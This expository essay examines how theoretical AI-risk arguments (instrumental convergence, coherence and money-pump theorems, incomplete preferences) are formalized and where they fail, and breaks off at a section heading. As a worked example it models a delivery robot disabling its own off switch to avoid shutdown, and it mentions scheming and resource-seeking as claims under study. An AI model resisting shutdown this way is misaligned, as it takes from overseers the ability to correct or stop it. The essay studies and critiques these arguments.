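# How theoretical arguments about AI risk are checked, and where they fail

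## The parts of a theoretical argument about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Much of the case for taking it seriously consists of theoretical arguments, which reason from general premises to what any sufficiently capable system would do. Some of these arguments use only ordinary words, others end in a theorem. Sceptics have theoretical arguments of their own. Four claims have drawn most of the attention:

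- Capable agents must maximize expected utility (a kind of weighted average, defined below), because any other way of choosing exposes them to sure losses.
- Most goals favour power: whatever an agent is ultimately after, it will usually do better with more resources and without a shutdown.
- Most of the goals that fit a system's training would lead it to scheme, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power or keep its goals later.
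- Nobody can guarantee that an advanced AI system is safe, because no single program can correctly answer every question about what other programs will do.

### Why the field argues from theory

When people first made these arguments, the systems of most concern did not exist, so the arguments could not be tested on them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless someone took explicit steps to prevent it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) was mainly about "a hypothetical superintelligent agent", a machine far better than any human at working out how to achieve its goals.

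Bostrom, a philosopher, saw three ways to predict what such a machine would do. If its designers are competent, the prediction can be based on the goals they meant to give it. If it is a software copy of a human mind, the prediction can be based on that human. If neither applies, the prediction can be based on which intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal, survival being the obvious example. This last method needs hardly any facts about the particular machine, so researchers could use it before they had one to study. Bostrom called the claim behind it instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defended this kind of prediction by comparing it to chess, where someone playing a much stronger program cannot predict its next move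 but can be very confident that it will win.

Omohundro's paper appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, and Bostrom's appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Much of the other early work was published as reports of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, or as posts on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Later versions went to machine-learning conferences and philosophy journals. Early researchers had nothing to test, but *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), from a conference on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), notes that researchers now have much more capable models to guide theory and to experiment on.

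The arguments also became more mathematical. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, theorists set out to prove the point because the informal versions had failed to persuade sceptics. A theorem removes some doubts, but it also adds steps, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on its situation, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. A *reward function* assigns a score to states or actions. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the program's policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Theorists also use reward functions to define imaginary agents that, by assumption, do whatever earns the most reward. The two uses are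 easy to confuse, but high scores in training do not by themselves show that a program pursues the score.

*Expected utility* is the average of the values of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet worth 10 or nothing on the toss of a fair coin has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses it over a sure 4 but not over a sure 6. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses this idea to argue that a system that maximizes expected utility will adopt the subgoal of getting more resources, because they usually make better outcomes possible.

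Many of the theorems use a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. Snakes and ladders would be an MDP if the player could choose between two different dice. The squares are the states, choosing a die is the action, the chosen die sets the probabilities, and reaching the last square earns the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the player got there.

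### Claim, formalization, proof, interpretation

An argument of this mathematical kind has four parts. It starts from an *informal claim* in ordinary words. The *formalization* replaces the claim with a mathematical model and defines the claim's words exactly. The *proof* derives a theorem within the model. The *interpretation* translates the theorem back into a claim about real AI systems.

This division has a precedent in research on other catastrophes. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) examined the safety case for particle colliders and separated three places where a scientific risk estimate can fail: the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculation. They had little need for a separate step of interpretation, since a model of a collider already describes the collider. That step matters much more for AI, where theorems about states and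 rewards are used to draw conclusions about machines that nobody has built.

A short invented argument shows how each part can fail. It borrows from Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, who reasoned that a machine whose goal is to play good chess, and which plays none while it is off, should try to stay on. Put a delivery robot in its place:

1. Informal claim: a capable delivery robot will resist shutdown, because a robot that is off delivers nothing.
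2. Formalization: the robot has ten days and earns 1 point for each day of deliveries. On the first day it can either deliver or spend the whole day disabling its off switch. If the switch still works that evening, people use it with probability *p*, and the robot stays off for good. Otherwise it delivers on all nine remaining days. A robot is "capable" if it follows the policy with the highest expected total. It "resists shutdown" if it picks an action that lowers its chance of being off the next day.
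3. Proof: disabling the switch removes the risk of losing nine days of points. So for any *p* above zero, however small, the best policy disables the switch.
4. Interpretation: capable AI systems will fight human control.

The informal claim is doubtful even before any mathematics, because being off is a loss only for a robot whose goal is to make as many deliveries as possible. If the goal is to deliver whatever people hand over until they call a halt, shutdown doesn't interfere with it, and a robot that just follows a painted line may have no goal at all. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) makes a similar objection to the chess example, arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space of games it searches, which doesn't include the off switch. Omohundro admits some exceptions, such as the "perverse" goal of turning oneself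 off, but thinks them irrelevant to most real systems. The two sides disagree about what real systems are like, which mathematics can't settle.

The error in the proof is more ordinary. It leaves out the point the robot loses on the first day by disabling the switch. A robot that leaves the switch alone earns 1 point that day and then, with probability 1 − *p*, another 9, so its expected total is 1 + 9(1 − *p*), or 10 − 9*p*. A robot that disables the switch earns nothing on the first day and then 9 points for certain. Disabling is therefore better only if *p* is greater than 1/9. At *p* = 1/10, the robot does better to leave the switch alone, by 9.1 to 9. Finding this mistake takes no knowledge of robots, and changing "any *p* above zero" to "any *p* above 1/9" makes the theorem true.

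The theorem still applies only to a warehouse where nobody checks the switch. When *p* = 1/2, disabling the switch is worth 9 to the robot and leaving it alone is worth 5.5. But if people inspect the switch every evening and scrap the robot if they find the damage, the result can change. If they have an even chance of finding it on the first evening and no chance after that, disabling is worth only 4.5, and the robot should leave the switch alone. Both calculations are correct, and which one applies to a real warehouse depends on what the people who work there do.

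An *unrealistic formalization* is a model whose assumptions do not hold, even roughly, for the systems the conclusion is about. Every model leaves something out, so an omission is not a fault in itself. Ord and colleagues ask only that a model be "adequate", meaning that it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the question requires. Their example of an inadequate model is the one used for the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and a bomb with a predicted yield of 4 to 8 megatons produced 15. MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* argues more broadly that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without losing something.

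The interpretation fails even if one grants the model and the repaired theorem. Suppose the robot has a worn battery instead of the switch. With probability *p*, the battery dies permanently on the first evening unless the robot spends the day replacing it. The numbers are the same as before, so the same theorem applies. In the proof's sense, a robot that changes its battery "resists shutdown", yet nobody would say that it fights human control. The phrase is a *smuggled definition*, a term that has a narrow meaning in the proof but that readers take in a broader sense in the conclusion. "Capable" has the same defect. In the proof it means finding the best policy exactly, which is much more than being competent at deliveries.

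Cryptography has had both correct theorems that relied on incomplete models and proofs that contained errors, and MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives an example of each. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break a certain encryption system only if they could factor a very large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a chosen message could break it much more easily. Rabin's theorem was correct, but its model did not include that attacker. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a "provably secure" signature scheme, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break it. The scheme's four-page security proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. A line-by-line check could have caught that error, but not the omission in Rabin's model.

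### A real argument in four parts

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a model for Omohundro's informal claim about resources. They divide a universe into regions, each with its own state. The agent acts in every region, and its actions can use up or yield resources, which make further actions possible. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these up, and follows a strategy with the highest total.

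The paper's main theorem concerns a region where nothing that happens affects the agent's utility. Suppose the agent can extract resources from that region without reducing its own stock, and that these resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could get without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. A toy universe made of bits illustrates the result. The agent can burn a bit for energy and spend the energy on setting other bits to 1. As long as there are enough zeros elsewhere to change, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it does not care about.

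There is little to dispute in the proof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. The argument depends almost entirely on the interpretation, in which the neglected region stands for the place where humans live. They conclude that Omohundro and Bostrom were right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". They acknowledge that no real system can literally maximize expected utility, because the computation is intractable, and that the real world has no sharp boundaries between regions. They also note that the agent in the model stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent self-preservation "only crudely", although self-preservation is what the chess robot was meant to illustrate.

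The theorems don't support the word "most" in their claim that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources. Every theorem in the paper is about what a single agent will do if certain conditions hold, and none involves counting agents or goals. A claim about "most" agents requires specifying which goals are possible and how to weigh them against one another, which later theorems about power-seeking attempt to do.

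### What a fault does to the conclusion

A fault in an argument leaves its conclusion unsupported, which is different from showing it false. Ord and colleagues put this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

An argument supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is right. Suppose a safety report puts this at one in a billion. A careful reader might allow a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even a proof that catastrophe is impossible, which sets P(X | A) to zero, doesn't remove the risk that remains if the proof is flawed.

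Ord and colleagues wrote about reassuring estimates, but they note that the same reasoning lowers very high ones. For example, a proof might, if sound, show that an AI catastrophe is 99% likely. A reader who thinks the proof has a 50% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should estimate the risk at 54.5%. If someone then finds a fatal error in the proof, the reader's estimate goes back to 10%.

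## Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent in their model maximizes expected utility. The usual defence is a *coherence argument*: an agent that chose in any other way would accept some series of trades certain to leave it worse off, and a highly capable agent would not do that. Omohundro made the argument in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed it at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, on the website Arbital, and compared the theorems behind it to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure".

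### The theorem and its four axioms

The best known of those theorems dates from the 1940s and is the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A sure outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
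- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance *p* of Y (and otherwise Z), whatever Z is and for any *p* above 0 and below 1.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to a sure Y, and a sure Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

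An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences with a certain structure can be described as maximizing some function.

To see where the utility numbers come from, suppose an agent's best outcome is a week in Rome, its worst is a week at work, and a week at a lake lies in between. Give Rome a utility of 1 and work a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between the lake and a gamble that gives Rome with that probability and work otherwise. If that probability is 0.7, the lake has a utility of 0.7. The independence axiom then ensures that expected utilities calculated from these numbers rank more complicated lotteries as the agent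 does.

The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. It does not involve trades or losses, and it does not show that any agent, capable or not, has such preferences. A coherence argument therefore also needs a reason why a capable agent would satisfy the axioms. The *money pump* is meant to provide that reason. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that is certain to leave the agent worse off.

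### Three cents poorer

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds C and would pay at least a cent to trade what it has for something it prefers. A trader offers B for C and one cent, then A for B and one cent, then C for A and one cent. The agent accepts each offer in turn. It now holds C again and is three cents poorer. A hundred more rounds would cost it another three dollars.

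*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with an example of someone who might really have such preferences. In 1955, a new professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, and that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step up in rank costs only a little money. But the professor also prefers the assistant post to the full one, because the difference in pay is now large. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the professor has paid $60 and is back at the original offer.

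This simple pump fails if the agent in the one-cent example knows all three offers in advance and knows that the trading ends when it refuses one. The agent would accept the last offer if it held A, so swapping B for A would leave it with C. Because it prefers B to C, it buys B for a cent and stops there, which is no loss by its own standards.

Gustafsson has a money pump that works even on an agent that plans ahead. The agent starts with A and is first offered the chance to pay a cent, keep A and end the trading. If it declines, it can swap A for B, and if it declines that too, it can swap A for C. Working backwards, the agent sees that it would swap A for C at the last step. The middle step is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and A less a cent, so it pays the cent. It could have kept A for nothing by declining every offer.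 By adding more steps, Gustafsson raises the amount the agent pays above a million dollars.

The reasoning relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it passed up earlier. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. The principle is easy to accept here, but much of the dispute about completeness depends on it.

### Preferences with gaps

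Completeness rules out what the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, in which an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. An agent with such a gap will still pick an option when it has to, and if its picks vary it can look indifferent, so completeness can seem too obvious to need a defence. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which Thornley posted on LessWrong under the name EJT, gives a test that distinguishes a gap from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

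There is also a money pump for preferential gaps, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. Suppose it starts with A. If a trader offers B for A, the agent may accept, since it has no preference against the swap. If the trader then offers A-minus for B, it may accept again and end up with the egg it started with but without the dollar.

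But the agent doesn't have to accept. Unlike an agent with circular preferences, it can refuse either trade without acting against any preference. It only needs to follow the rule of never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down, so once it has given up A, it refuses A-minus.

Thornley also shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards. In the simplest case, suppose the agent turned down A and took B, and a trader now offers C, which the agent prefers to B. The rule would forbid C only if the agent preferred A to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to B, and would not have taken B.

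A commenter found a case where the rule, as first stated, gives the wrong answer. Suppose an agent turns down a sure $5 for a gamble it prefers, and the gamble pays only $1. Someone then offers $4 in place of the $1. Under the rule, the agent must refuse the $4, because it is worse than the $5 the agent turned down. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about how its gambles turned out.

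Gustafsson has a stronger argument for completeness, which Thornley answers in a note. By Separability, an agent that holds the album (B) does nothing irrational by swapping it for A-minus, since the dollar it gave up earlier no longer matters. But making both trades is irrational, so the first trade must be the mistake. An agent should therefore keep A whenever the alternative leads to a choice between A-minus and B. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a money pump in which an agent with gaps in its preferences has to take a loss.

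Thornley replies that Gustafsson is trying to show what rationality requires, whereas a coherence argument has to predict what advanced AI systems will do. That prediction requires the premise that such systems will in fact ignore options they have turned down. A system that follows Thornley's rule does not ignore them, and it has an obvious reason to follow the rule, which protects it from the money pump. Thornley's reply seems right about prediction, but it doesn't settle whether Gustafsson is right about rationality.

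### The theorems that people cited

Thornley's broader complaint is that Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others wrote as if a theorem showed that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is open to sure losses. Thornley went through the results they cited and found that none of them establishes this.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it leaves gaps open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences obey the four axioms exactly when they maximize expected utility | Completeness is an axiom, and losses play no part |
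| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar representations; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | They start from axioms about preferences, and losses play no part |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that lose for certain if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | It constrains beliefs, and losses play no part |
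| Complete class | A policy escapes domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent must maximize expected utility. One policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Suppose that a raincoat scores 3 in rain and 3 in sun, an umbrella 4 and 0, a sunhat 0 and 4, and going out with nothing 2 and 2. The raincoat dominates going out with nothing. Each of the other three policies has the highest expected score for some probability of rain. The umbrella is best when rain is more than 75% likely, the sunhat when it is less than 25% likely, and the raincoat in between. The theorem generalizes this pattern by showing that, under certain conditions, every policy that isn't dominated maximizes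 expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

The theorem does link domination to expected utility, but it assumes that each outcome already has a numerical score. If an agent has a preference gap between two outcomes, no such scores can express its preferences, and the proof does not apply. In terms of the four-part division, the proofs are sound but the interpretation fails, because people mistake an assumption of the theorems for a conclusion about agents.

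### Replies under the post

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the title was plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and concern coherence. By the same reasoning, he wrote, one could say there are no voting impossibility theorems because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Thornley answered that the post used the term as earlier authors had, and listed more than a dozen papers and posts that make the disputed claim. The title's wording provoked the dispute, but there was also a substantive error. Omohundro had written that a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing, and an agent that has gaps in its preferences and follows Thornley's rule is a counterexample.

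Habryka also doubted that anyone held the view under attack, since a very powerful AI might maximize expected utility in everything except one trivial matter that never comes up, and no one would care. Thornley replied that the target was a weaker claim than Habryka supposed, namely that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility takes a sure loss in at least *some* situation. That claim is false even if one allows every situation imaginable.

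Habryka's most useful challenge was to ask for a realistic case, "an actual concrete situation that doesn't seem very dumb", in which a powerful and economically useful system has incomplete preferences. Thornley answered that he was working on it. Another commenter suggested three cases. Complete preferences might require too much computation. A system might learn human values, including the gaps in them. Or its developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations, whatever trade it is offered. These cases are plausible, but they don't show that a system with many gaps in its preferences would do as well as its competitors.

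Yudkowsky claimed to refute the post by supplying the missing theorem. He argued that an agent with circular preferences loses three pennies to the usual money pump. If an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them "in whatever direction is most useful for completing money-pump cycles", and the agent should not object. He concluded that preferences must be transitive and complete, that the complete class theorem finishes the proof, and that at least one coherence theorem therefore exists.

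Thornley gave two answers. First, the three-penny pump shows only that preferences must not run in a circle. This is a weaker requirement than transitivity, because an agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. Second, an agent that follows the rule does object to a swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has already turned down.

Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of the agent doing something incoherent but not dominated. Thornley pointed out that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, and repeated the case of A, A-minus and B. In terms of behaviour, the agent sometimes takes the plain egg when the only other option is the album, but it never does so after giving up the egg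 with a dollar. The agent doesn't lose money by behaving this way, and no fixed ranking of eggs and albums produces this behaviour.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, suggested that after enough choices the agent would behave as if its preferences were complete, because each time it turns something down, the rule further restricts what it can choose later. Thornley agreed that a wide enough variety of past choices would have that effect, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

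A commenter challenged Thornley on transitivity with an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. If the agent is offered A or C and picks C, it will pay a penny to move to B and another to move to A, ending up with A less two pennies when it could have had A at the start. An agent that knows the offers in advance would avoid this by picking A. But Thornley conceded that real AI systems may often not know what offers are coming, in which case there may be reason to expect them to have transitive preferences.

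### Would such an agent fill its gaps?

Steiner's worry has a more developed form. John Wentworth had argued in 2019 that a group of agents who each hold a veto can have incomplete preferences without harm. Nate Soares of MIRI changed his mind, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the reason. Two friends, John and David, share a pizza and take a trade only if both of them like the new topping better. Their utilities are:

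| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so their preferences as a pair have a gap. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up that veto, mushroom could become anchovy and anchovy could become pepperoni. If each change happened ten times over many evenings, John would lose 10 units of utility on the first and gain 20 on the second, while David would gain 20 and lose 10, leaving both 10 ahead. But if the second change happened thirty times and the first still only ten, David would lose 10 overall and refuse the deal. Wentworth and Lorell therefore choose at random which vetoes to drop, with probabilities that keep the total number of anchovy pizzas the same, so the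 only net effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni.

They conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has an incentive to rewrite itself into an expected utility maximizer. The pattern is the same as in the pump for gaps, with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy replacing A, A-minus and B. They present the argument as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign, and the contract may fail if they expect different offers. Making contracts also takes resources, and economists have proved that rational traders with private information cannot always reach a deal that would benefit both.

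The pair also begins with a poor rule. An agent that follows it never trades across a gap, so it passes up pepperoni even when it could get there by trading for anchovy first. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a better rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans, discards any plan that is worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. As it goes along, it also avoids any plan that was worse than an alternative it had earlier. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Its preferences need not be complete or fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which at least one step is a strict preference.

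Petersen then argues that such an agent does not end up acting as if it had no gaps. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water might arbitrarily pick hay and walk towards it. An observer can now predict where the mule will go, but that does not mean the mule prefers hay, and it may choose water the next day. When an agent discovers options new to it, its earlier choices can force a later one. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into separate classes, such as eggs and albums, with every option comparable to the others in its class and to none outside it, the choice between the best of each class always stays open.

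That condition is demanding. Most people who cannot choose between the egg and the album would take the egg if it came with a million dollars, and then the classes are no longer separate. Wentworth raised a different objection in the comments, arguing that what matters for safety is what the agent does, and that once it has settled on a plan it behaves just like an agent with complete preferences that favour that plan. On this view, the gaps in its preferences disappear at the first moment of choice. Petersen replied that a single choice reveals very little about preferences, since the same agent might choose differently next time. They agreed that the question is whether an agent's behaviour can keep showing a gap in a rich environment, but did not settle it.

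The answer matters because Thornley wants to use gaps in AI systems' preferences to make them safer. An agent with a preference gap between being shut down and staying on would not give up anything to bring about either, so it would not protect its off switch or press it. This possible use is also the best reply to Habryka's challenge, because it gives developers a reason to build agents with gaps on purpose.

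### Continuity has no pump

The continuity axiom would still lack support even if every argument for completeness succeeded. Gustafsson claims to have good money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The philosopher Adam Bales makes this gap central to *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers a sure B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It will then pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 0.1% or one in a billion. Each penny removes some risk of C, so the payments aren't a sure loss, even though they look foolish.

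Bales sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to avoid such behaviour. A system that cares about suffering in proportion to the number who suffer might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad, and accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it.

Safety researchers may want systems that violate continuity. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that a human's instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over the system's other tasks, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for evading it. Such a system would accept doing worse at its task to avoid even a tiny chance of disobeying. They also argue against assuming that human preferences are complete. Developers commonly train language models on the judgements of people who must pick the better of two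 answers. Someone who finds the answers incomparable picks arbitrarily and may reverse the choice later, and a system that learns from those choices will model the person as irrational.

### The version that survives

An agent does not always have to maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses. There is good support for a narrower requirement on agents that have complete preferences, know which offers are coming, and ignore options they have passed up. If such an agent has circular preferences, a series of trades (a "money pump") will cost it money. Gustafsson's further pumps show the same for preferences that violate transitivity or independence. If we also assume continuity, for which there is no such pump, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that an agent that avoids these losses maximizes expected utility.

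*The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops the completeness axiom from a standard system and proves that a set of expected utilities then represents the agent's preferences. This is a weaker description than a single expected utility. In the holiday example, an agent might prefer the lake when the chance of Rome is below 60%, prefer the gamble when it is above 80%, and leave the two unranked in between. Any utility for the lake from 0.6 to 0.8 then fits its choices. The agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set gives it a higher value.

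Even under this weaker version, an agent prefers more resources if every function in its set assigns them a higher value, whatever gaps its preferences have elsewhere. Incomplete preferences make a system safer only if the gaps are in the right places, such as between shutdown and continued operation, and stay there. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, also proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options cannot satisfy both independence and negative dominance. Negative dominance is the seemingly obvious principle that someone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one of the second.

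Defenders of coherence arguments can fall back on a claim about likelihood. One commenter on Thornley's post suggested that anyone who tries to build the most powerful agent possible will probably get something close to an expected utility maximizer. Thornley replied that this could well be right, and that he was mainly arguing against the idea that a powerful agent that isn't an expected utility maximizer will become one to avoid being exploited. The commenter's claim is about what training produces, so it needs evidence from trained systems, and researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models' preferences are. The claim also needs a limit on what counts as a utility function, because without a limit any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

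## Words that mean more in the conclusion than in the proof

In 2018, in response to Yudkowsky's coherence argument, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed how little "utility maximizer" means when nothing limits the utility function. In ordinary speech, the term means a machine that has a goal and rearranges the world to achieve it, but in the theorem it means anything whose choices score highest on some function. Shah pointed out that this covers every possible behaviour.

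### A utility function for a twitch

Suppose a robot arm jerks left or right once a second, as random numbers dictate, and over three seconds it goes left, right, right. A utility function can assign 1 to that exact history and 0 to each of the seven other possible histories. Nothing the arm could have done would have scored higher, so it maximized that utility function. The research group AI Impacts accepts in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates what it did above everything else.

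One can also write a function that fits everything an agent would do, including in situations that never arise. It gives the agent 1 point for each step on which it follows its actual policy, and no points from the first departure onwards. Without the second condition, departing from the policy could score higher than following it. Suppose the policy leads to the agent's destruction after three steps, but a single departure would keep it running for ten. Following the policy would then earn 3 points, and departing from it once would earn 9.

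Such a function predicts nothing beyond what the policy already predicts. For example, it doesn't help us predict whether the arm will resist shutdown, because if the arm goes limp when someone unplugs it, then its utility function gave a 1 to going limp at that moment.

Shah also asked what the axioms would add in a universe where an AI system could predict everything exactly. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous there too. But that universe has no gambles, so independence and continuity don't constrain the agent, and the other axioms require only that it can rank outcomes from best to worst. Having such a ranking doesn't imply that the agent will take over the world. Any danger comes from which outcomes it ranks highest, and the axioms don't restrict those.

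Calling an agent a "utility maximizer" rules out some behavior if utility may depend only on the state of the world at one moment, such as how many parcels have arrived and how much fuel is left. A robot that carries a parcel out and straight back then does worse than one that leaves it alone, because it has used fuel without delivering anything. But this restriction is an extra assumption about what the agent cares about. Some things people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise, depend on what happened earlier.

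In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right, because the axioms govern preferences at one moment, while real behaviour happens over time. Suppose a customer chooses tea over coffee on Monday, coffee over juice on Tuesday, and juice over tea on Wednesday. These choices form a circle, but they aren't necessarily inconsistent, since the customer's tastes may have changed or the customer may like variety. Tea on Monday and tea on Wednesday may not be the same option. To find an inconsistency, an observer has to decide which differences between occasions matter to the customer, and the axioms don't specify this. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence that the post relied on, but still agreed with its overall argument.

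One reviewer thought Shah had refuted something Yudkowsky never meant. The reviewer read Yudkowsky as assuming that an agent has goals and arguing only that it should pursue them by maximizing expected utility. Shah replied that readers were coming away with the stronger claim anyway. Shah also thought that people probably would build AI systems with goals, but objected to presenting that forecast as a consequence of a theorem.

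### Does avoiding waste lead to goals?

Katja Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, published by AI Impacts in 2021. Grace accepts that any behaviour maximizes something but argues that coherence still matters because of the incentives it creates. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards, so it has a reason to reform itself. Its designers also have a reason to build something less wasteful, and less wasteful competitors will tend to displace it.

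This argument is reasonable, but it is no longer a theorem. The mathematics shows which patterns of choice are wasteful for an agent with given preferences. Whether a system can notice the waste and rewrite itself, whether its designers care about the waste, and whether competition punishes it are empirical questions. The twitching arm wastes nothing by the standards of its own utility function, so it is under no such pressure. Grace concedes that the pressure probably vanishes for agents with no goals, and that its strength elsewhere is unclear. AI Impacts claims only that there is some pressure on agents that are already somewhat goal-directed.

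Coherence also doesn't imply any particular goal. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can escape the money pump by reversing any one of those preferences, or by becoming indifferent between all three. Pressure to avoid waste doesn't favour any of these changes over the others.

Yudkowsky's answer to Shah relies on training. If developers score a system on later outcomes, strategies that go in circles score badly, so training should remove them, along with any preference for histories full of circular trades. This is plausible for systems trained on long tasks with checkable results. But it depends on what developers reward and how training responds, so experiments could contradict it.

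Two commenters disagreed about how widely this kind of selection applies. One imagined a classroom stock market where the students don't care about ending up with pretend money and only want prices to match their favourite funny numbers, so nobody takes the easy profits. The other replied that those students would soon run out of pretend money, leaving the market to players who trade coherently. The reply works only if players who run out of money lose their influence and at least one player wants the profits. Both conditions are common in real markets, but no coherence theorem guarantees them.

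### The good regulator theorem

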